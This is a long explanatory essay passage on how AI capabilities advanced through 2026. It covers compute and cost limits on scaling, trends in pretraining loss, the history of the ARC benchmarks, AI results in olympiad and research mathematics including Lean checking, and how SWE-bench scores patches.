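### How long the growth can last

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electric power was the tightest constraint. Chip supply would allow a run a few times larger, and data supply one about ten times larger, though with wide uncertainty. Public text written by people could run short between 2026 and 2032, but developers can train on the same text several times or generate more.

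Money may be the next limit. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4 times a year and expected it to pass $1 billion in 2027. Seven more years at that rate would bring the cost of a single run to about $460 billion. A further increase of about 1,000-fold in computing power therefore looks possible on the present trend, but a million-fold increase does not, unless chips or methods improve much faster.

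Some developers already seem to be using less computing power than the trend predicts. At a growth rate of 4.1 times a year from GPT-4, a leading model of 2026 should have used about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶, and many used much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures from the company's chief science officer. Those models are far more capable than GPT-4, so know-how must have made up for much of the missing computing power.

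Safety concerns have recently begun to limit scaling too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI had temporarily slowed its scaling and was holding back its largest planned training run. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, though Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. A six-week delay hardly matters to a five-year forecast, but a lasting cap on compute would matter a great deal.

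Gundlach and colleagues think progress in methods might slow substantially if compute were capped, since so much of it came from ideas that help only with more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is probably small, because companies measure their gains over months, and compute does not grow much in that time. In an example with invented numbers, a company finds that this year's methods are worth a factor of 3 at this year's compute, but they would still be worth 2.5 at last year's. Both views could be right, because methods might improve almost as much as before for a year or two after compute was frozen, while the next idea as important as the transformer went unnoticed because nobody could test it at the scale where it helps.

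### The fall in pretraining loss

AI companies' own measurements are the newest evidence on whether know-how is still accumulating. Pretraining loss is a language model's average prediction penalty on text it has not seen, measured before the later stages of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the company's model that began to produce important results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

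In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. On that fit, the loss fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because under them each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

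The acceleration has possible explanations other than a change in the nature of progress. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused compute took effect at once. If so, the steep rise is partly catch-up and will flatten. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens.

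Pretraining progress slowed in 2024, but machine learning had not reached its limit. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed press reports that all three leading companies were disappointed with their latest large training runs. Pretraining sped up again in 2026, and models had kept improving in the meantime. IT之家 gives almost identical losses for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, 0.904 and 0.902, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

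So know-how was still improving quickly in 2026, and the failure of 2024 models at a task is not a fair test of the methods now in use. The loss curve doesn't show which tasks models will be able to do next. OpenAI expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, only about half a year after 0.76 at the recent rate, but does not know what they will be.

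## The ARC puzzles

Sceptics can attribute a model's success on a benchmark to training on plenty of similar material. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed a benchmark in 2019 to answer this objection. Every puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. A hand-coded program won the first public contest. Machine-learning systems have since overtaken it on the original puzzles and done well on two harder versions, though this may be partly because developers have learned to train for this kind of test.

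### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If one person needs 100 games to reach a certain standard at chess and another needs 10,000, the first is the more efficient learner, although their skill is now the same.

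Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, his measure is roughly the average, over a range of tasks, of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Prior knowledge is what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system. ARC is therefore designed to keep prior knowledge and experience small and equal for everyone, by giving few examples and requiring only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

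Intelligence may involve more than efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts efficiency as one manifestation of it. Efficiency matters for the extrapolation argument because no developer can prepare a system for every task people do at work.

### A puzzle in words

ARC puzzles use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. Each has a few demonstrations, usually two to six, that show a grid before and after some change. The solver then has to make the same change to a new grid, and gets credit only if every square is right. Here is an invented example:

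- **First demonstration:** A red shape of four squares floats on the left and a blue shape of two squares on the right. Afterwards the blue shape has gone and the red one rests on the bottom row.
- **Second demonstration:** A single red square floats on the left and a green shape of three squares on the right. Afterwards only the green shape remains, on the bottom row.
- **Test:** A blue shape of five squares floats on the left and a yellow shape of two squares on the right.

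After the first demonstration, the rule could be to keep the red shape, the left-hand shape or the larger shape, and let it fall. The second demonstration rules out the first two options, so the rule is to keep the larger shape. The answer is the blue shape alone, on the bottom row.

### From hand-written operations to o3

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept some of them hidden. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a three-month competition on hidden puzzles that the contest website Kaggle ran in 2020. The winner, who competed as "icecuber", wrote a program with a large set of operations on grids, such as picking out an object or reflecting a pattern. The program tried sequences of these operations, kept the ones that reproduced the demonstrations, and applied them to the test grid. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Searching for longer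 rules was impractical, because 100 operations can form 10,000 two-step sequences but 100 million four-step sequences.

Language models did much worse at first. When asked directly for the answer, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, although it had far more training. Chollet had doubted that making these models larger would give them this ability, and he was right for those four years.

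Two changes in 2024 raised the scores. The first was test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on each puzzle before answering it. A program can turn four demonstrations into hundreds of training examples by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. The ARChitects, a team that used this method, won the 2024 contest with a score of 53.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

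The second change was training language models to reason at length. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize first estimated that the lower score cost about $20 a puzzle, then raised its estimate to about $200. At those rates, the higher score cost about $3,400 or $34,000 a puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. OpenAI had also included most of the public training puzzles in o3's training data. Even so, o3 had to find new rules in the hidden puzzles, which larger models not trained to reason at length had almost never done.

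### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or use a rule that changes with the context. ARC Prize estimated that o3 would score about 4% on it.

The winner of the 2025 contest, NVARC, used learned networks and scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. Larger commercial models scored higher but cost more. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system from the company Poetiq reached 54% at about $30, according to ARC Prize (2025). Poetiq had earlier reported a higher score, above the human average of 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

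Poetiq's system combined a loop designed by people with language models that propose a solution, check it and revise it. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, explains that it helps to have the model write its proposed rule as a program, because a program always gives the same output for the same grid and the loop can therefore test it on the demonstrations. This is the 2020 winner's method, with the large difference that a learned model now suggests which programs to try, so nobody has to list the operations beforehand.

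By July 2026, general models scored over 90% without such a loop. In the 2026 contest, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, and Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won with 91.25%. Its system ran offline on open-source AI, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning as well as adaptation during the test, so some of the leading entries were probably hybrids.

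Hand-coding can still help solve ARC puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural networks that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, far behind the leaders, but cost only $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, which won the contest with 24%, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, though the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles.

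### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the format changed because the earlier puzzles supplied all the information at the start, whereas an agent in the real world usually has to find it.

The scoring rewards systems for learning quickly. *Schema* (2026) gives the score for each completed level as (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15, where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system took. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. Suppose a game has three levels, weighted 1, 2 and 3. A system that matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2 and fails level 3 scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6, or 25%.

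People could solve every game. The best AI model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The article also reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness (the software that connects a model to a task) containing strategies written by hand for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Like XCON's rules, the strategies were useless outside the case they were written for.

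Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Its higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. This harness also required no knowledge of the games, unlike the one built for Opus 4.6.

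With these memory features, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. The human baseline was the second-best of ten players at launch and is now the median player. This makes the scoring more lenient, but it can't explain the rise in scores. If the median player took twice as many actions as the second-best, the change would at most quadruple a score, raising GPT-5.5's 0.43% to no more than 1.7%.

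These are the main results in order, with the latest scores for each version:

| Version | Date | System | Score | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% | Hand-coded, with search |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | The ARChitects | 53.5% | Learned |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7–87.5% | Learned |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | Learned |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC | 24% | Learned |
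| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% | Hybrid |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | Learned |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model | 91.25% | Learned or hybrid |
| ARC-AGI-3, contest | December 2026 | Tufa Labs | 72.56% | Hybrid |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Learned |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's memory features | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Learned |

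### Can developers buy a high ARC score?

Chollet kept the test puzzles hidden, but their format is public, so a developer can train on thousands of imitations. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that trained only on ARC data for about four hours on one processor. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles, which is roughly o3's lower score. Because the network can do nothing else, a score like that is not by itself a sign of general ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the same worry, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

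The network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so the harder version does separate it from the large general models. But those models may also have been trained on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 was the first leading model Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though it can't show what data Anthropic used.

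People also bring experience to these games, since most have played others. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes inside the game, while Chollet's formula also divides by what the player knew beforehand. Astra's low action count is therefore evidence that it learns quickly within a game, but weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defined it.

The tests also don't measure lasting learning. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that "skill acquisition" in ARC means working out a rule within one puzzle, not continual learning. A language model could therefore get a perfect score and still be open to Sutton's complaint that such models don't keep learning from experience after release.

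### Did learning win, or did the test keep moving?

The table strongly supports the single-task claim. Chollet designed ARC to withhold the many examples that learning usually depends on, and learning still overtook hand-written operations. This should count for more than a win at Go, because learning would have been less likely to succeed on ARC if it could not lead to general AI. But larger networks trained only to predict text did not achieve this. Success required training in reasoning and extra compute when answering, so the history supports machine learning in general more than any fixed method.

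On the other hand, every new version exposed a weakness that the previous one had not. Models that could infer one rule often failed to combine several, and models that could do both could do almost nothing when they had to discover the goal. So o3's score of 87.5% in 2024 was not a sign of general ability.

However, the low scores at each launch are weaker evidence than they look. ARC Prize designs new versions around what current models can't do, and calls the gap it measures a moving target, so models would score badly at launch whether or not machine learning was on the way to general AI. How long each version lasted is more informative. Scores reached 87.5% on the first after five years, passed 90% on the second within 16 months, and reached 99.9% on the third in six months. In July, when the best score on the third version was 7.8%, Alberto extended the trend line in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*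 and predicted, roughly correctly, that the version would be solved by the end of the year. Part of this speed may come from developers training for the tests, so it may overstate how quickly general ability is improving.

Chollet has not treated any of these scores as achieving general AI. By the standard he set in 2024, general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, he added that such a system should not need people to guide it through each task. He does accept general-purpose memory features. In July 2026, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark are not.

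Chollet also reviewed ARC Prize's analysis of Astra. In it, ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not general AI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. That would be a change of direction, because inventing new ideas is not easy for ordinary people either.

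### Humanity's First Exam

Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI are now scarce. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 of them, collected at Google. In one, the solver sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, the solver must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

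Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling from its floor. The ceiling is what the model can do at least once in several attempts, and the floor is what it does correctly every time, including on slightly different versions of the same question. They measured both by grouping the questions into families of four. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and every family was within their ceiling. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

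Much of that fall comes from small errors adding up, as in LeCun's calculation. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Employers care about reliability because a job consists of many steps. But single questions don't test whether a model can correct its mistakes along the way.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. ARC's puzzles had largely not exposed this weakness, because models usually receive them as rows of numbers and don't have to interpret a photograph. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its scores understate how reliable models are on everyday questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam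 over the previous six months and invites the public to submit new questions that models still fail.

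## Mathematics

The best chess program is a hybrid, and so were some of the leading ARC entries, but in mathematics hybrids quickly lost their lead. In 2024 the strongest systems on competition problems paired a neural network with hand-written reasoning software. A year later general language models scored higher without that software, and in 2026 they began to settle famous open problems. Hand-written code is still important for checking the proofs.

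### AlphaGeometry

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. It sets six problems worth seven points each, and usually at least one requires a proof about a geometric diagram. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in January, combines a language model with a deduction engine. The engine applies human-written geometric rules to a diagram until nothing new follows. Many proofs also require adding a point or line to the diagram, which the engine cannot do, so the language model proposes these additions.

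Here is a simplified example, a proof that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

1. The engine applies its rules to the triangle and finds nothing that settles the question.
2. The language model proposes a new point D, halfway between B and C.
3. The engine now finds that triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths.
4. Their angles must therefore match, so the angles at B and C are equal.

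*AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how, on a harder problem, the model proposes another point and the engine tries again until the proof is complete.

Few human proofs of this kind exist in a form that a computer can read, so *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) used generated training data. The software drew random diagrams, and the engine deduced everything it could about each one. The software then worked backwards from each conclusion to find points that the proof used but the statement didn't mention. The language model had to learn to propose such points. The hand-written engine was therefore essential both for producing about 100 million training examples and for solving the problems.

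AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, using a language model to propose extra points for the diagram and a symbolic engine to deduce the proof. In the original tests, the same engine solved 14 problems alone and 18 when hand-written rules chose the points. It therefore solved seven more problems with the learned proposals than with the hand-written rules.

### Wu's method

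The hand-coded rival used a technique for turning geometry into algebra, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. For example, to prove that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle, we can put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the third corner at (*x*, *y*). That corner is on the circle, so *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 0. The angle there is a right angle if (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1) + *y*² = 0, which multiplies out to the same equation, so the theorem is true. On harder problems, the program eliminates one variable after another by dividing polynomials. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose three corners lie in a straight line.

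Google DeepMind's announcement credited Wu's method with solving only 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it again and solved 15, although their software could not express four of the others. The method solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each on an ordinary laptop. Two of the 15 were problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, so the two methods together solved 27.

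| Solver | Type | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | Hand-coded | 14 |
| Wu's method | Hand-coded | 15 |
| Average contestant | Human | 15.2 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | Hand-coded | 18 |
| Wu's method and the engine | Hand-coded | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | Human | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | Hybrid | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | Human | 25.9 |
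| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | Hybrid | 27 |

AlphaGeometry therefore solved four more problems than the hand-coded method, rather than the fifteen more in the original comparison. That comparison had used a weak version of the method, much as the film-review comparison had used a weak competitor, a list of ten words.

Sinha and colleagues thought that purely traditional methods might overtake AlphaGeometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a method that chooses the extra points with heuristics instead of a language model. Google DeepMind also improved its hybrid's language model and engine. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), the second version solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first.

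Hand-coding has thus stayed competitive on olympiad geometry, but the task is narrow. Wu's method works only on problems that people can express as equations, and it does not help with most of the other problems in the contest.

### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the whole International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems. AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry problem. AlphaProof, which learned by a method based on AlphaZero's, worked on the rest and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total.

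In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that both worked in ordinary language from start to finish. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI's model kept to the contestants' time limits and had no access to the internet, code or mathematical software. Three former medallists graded its proofs. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold medal by the end of 2025 below 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria.

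OpenAI said this was a general reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for the Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had told a Stanford mathematician about a year earlier that improving general reasoning was the most promising route to hard mathematics. The result supports Brown's view, and it came after hybrid systems had led on Olympiad problems for only about 18 months.

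### Open problems in 2026

Unlike competition problems, research problems often have no known solution. In February 2026 OpenAI tried one of its models on First Proof, a set of problems that specialists had drawn from their own research. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) judged that at least five of the model's attempts were probably correct, and noted that this was hard to establish without experts.

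In May a model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained for mathematics or given software for searching through proof strategies. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that the model mainly used tools from algebraic number theory rather than geometry.

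Three more results came within seven weeks of each other in the autumn. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is that waves can focus extremely sharply only very briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation, according to OpenAI's statement as reported in ITHome's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026).

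VP ≠ VNP concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 13 rows, both formulas contain more than six billion products, but mathematicians know shortcuts for the determinant. The theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another about six hours later. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* notes that the two proofs take different approaches. In its paper, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic credits "an internal research Claude model" with the discovery.

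The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture said that any space that can stretch into a four-dimensional sphere without tearing can also do so smoothly, without creases. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) recounts that John Milnor found exceptions in seven dimensions in 1956, but the four-dimensional case remained open. On 4 December OpenAI published a disproof by an internal model, which constructed four-dimensional exceptions.

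These results cover only some of the problems the models tried. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 groups of results after giving a model about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9% even counting partial solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company has not said which problems the model failed to solve. However, OpenAI did not push the model very hard. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, with an average of about three hours' computing for each.

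### What Lean does

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Hundreds of volunteers have since written a library of definitions and theorems for it. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

For example, suppose *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers. Lean will accept a proof that shows *a* + *b* is even by writing it as 2(*m* + *n*). If the next step is that *a* + *b* must be divisible by 4, Lean will reject the proof. It applies the same rules to a proof of a million lines, whoever wrote it.

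Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, or whether it matches the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem differs from the proof in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), though Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a solution. The Lean proof about four-dimensional spheres also uses a different argument from the main paper. It establishes that the conjecture is false but doesn't cover the papers' further claims, as ITHome's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* explains.

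A bug in the checker could also cause errors, but this is less worrying because people have written several checkers independently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP passed three of them.

Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts months or years. Models now also do much of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely without help.

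### Are these systems hybrids?

Gary Marcus thinks recent progress supports combining neural networks with symbolic methods. In a 2025 essay that The Decoder summarises, he argued that language models increasingly rely on symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, to overcome the limits of neural networks. An interpreter follows exact rules that people wrote, so a model that needs one is a hybrid. The same argument applies to a model that needs Lean.

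The mathematics systems of 2024 clearly relied on symbolic methods. AlphaGeometry would not have worked without its symbolic engine, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* says that systems of this type depended heavily on symbolic checking, both to produce training data and to search for proofs.

It fits the later systems less well. The 2025 Olympiad models had no engine. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found ten new results and then wrote the Lean versions. The proof of local smoothing also came a day before its Lean version. Lean can reject a bad step, but it could not have suggested the new equation that proof depends on. Without Lean, the model would still have found the proof, but people would have had less reason to believe it.

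The earlier history of automated proof also suggests that a lack of checking was not what limited earlier programs. Programs with hand-written search have produced exact, checkable proofs since the 1950s. In 1996, one of them settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem about a short list of algebraic laws. But in the decades when these programs had no serious competition from learning, they produced a much narrower range of results than language models did in 2026.

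Marcus could answer that a checker may have been used during training instead. Training a model on practice problems requires some way to choose which attempts to reinforce. If this is done with a hand-written program, some of the model's ability comes from hand-coding, even if the model takes the exam without that program. OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show whether this happened. Marcus called the 2025 result impressive but asked how the model's architecture and training data differed from those of earlier models, and OpenAI did not say.

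Even if Marcus is right about training, this would vindicate only a small part of hand-coded AI. XCON's rules contained what experts knew about configuring computers. Lean's rules define what counts as a valid proof but not how to find one, just as the rules of chess don't explain how to play well. Sutton's bitter lesson is about the expert knowledge, which the models now learn, so learning has largely replaced the hybrid for finding proofs. A hand-written checker is still essential when nobody has time to read the results. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI supplied machine-checkable proofs for only 127 of its 372 groups in October, and the three papers it has withdrawn had none.

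### How much depends on automatic checking

A reliable checker makes even a low success rate useful. If each attempted proof has a 1% chance of being right, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The checker picks out the correct proofs, on average five in 500, which someone would otherwise have to find by hand. Those proofs can also be used to train the next model, which then starts with a higher success rate.

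Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think* (2025) that reinforcement learning could give language models expert-level reliability "given the right feedback loop". He said researchers had shown this conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming.

The Olympiad result a few months later suggests that the feedback can be less exact than this. No simple program can grade a long proof in ordinary language. The mathematician Terence Tao had said that June that developers could not hire enough people to grade such proofs for training, but OpenAI's model learned to write them. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said the same reinforcement learning system had also helped train an agent for everyday computer tasks and a model that came second in a programming contest.

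General improvements appear to help mathematics too. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems after their pretraining loss fell, although the company measures that loss on code. Some researchers think that practice on hard mathematics could in turn improve models' logic and persistence in other subjects, according to Digi24's *Ar putea fi „cel mai important moment din istoria matematicii* (2026).

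Results from other kinds of research are much less impressive. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* describes a test from July 2026 in which leading agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The original researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They said the agents judged poorly what was worth publishing and failed to abandon dead ends. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders were comparing the agents' work with their own. But at about the same time, OpenAI's model found its ten mathematical results for roughly $2,000.

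Ease of checking doesn't explain all such differences. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though code is usually easier to test than a judgement about whether training is going well. The coding tasks may have been harder.

The proofs should count as stronger evidence about general AI than an ordinary win on an easily scored task. The illustrative figures used earlier put the chance of such a win at 0.9 if learning is the route to general AI and 0.7 if it is a dead end, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.3. But 0.7 looks far too high for conjectures that specialists had failed to settle for decades. Lowering it to 0.3 raises the ratio to 3. The three autumn results should not each count as a separate factor of 3, because they came from similar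 models at almost the same time.

They also cover only part of a mathematician's job, because people again chose and stated the problems. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Lean can confirm an answer, but it can't measure how much mathematicians will learn from pursuing a question, so developers have no comparable signal for training models to ask good questions.

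## Software engineering

A computer can check much of the work in programming, as it can in mathematics, by running the program and comparing its output with the right answers. But a firm also has to understand its software, change it for years and pay for its mistakes, and no automatic test covers all of that. Programming also affects the extrapolation argument, because sceptics cited industry's hand-written software as a success for hand-coding, and learned systems now write much of that software.

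### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from the history of 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each problem began as an issue, meaning a report of a bug or a request for a feature, which a developer resolved with a patch, a set of changes to the code. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own patch without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the patch has to pass two sets of tests:

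- tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue
- tests that pass both before and after the fix, which catch damage to other features

Suppose a function for sorting names crashes when the list is empty. The first set of tests would run it on an empty list, and the second would check that it still sorts ordinary lists. A patch that always returned an empty list would pass the first set and fail the second.

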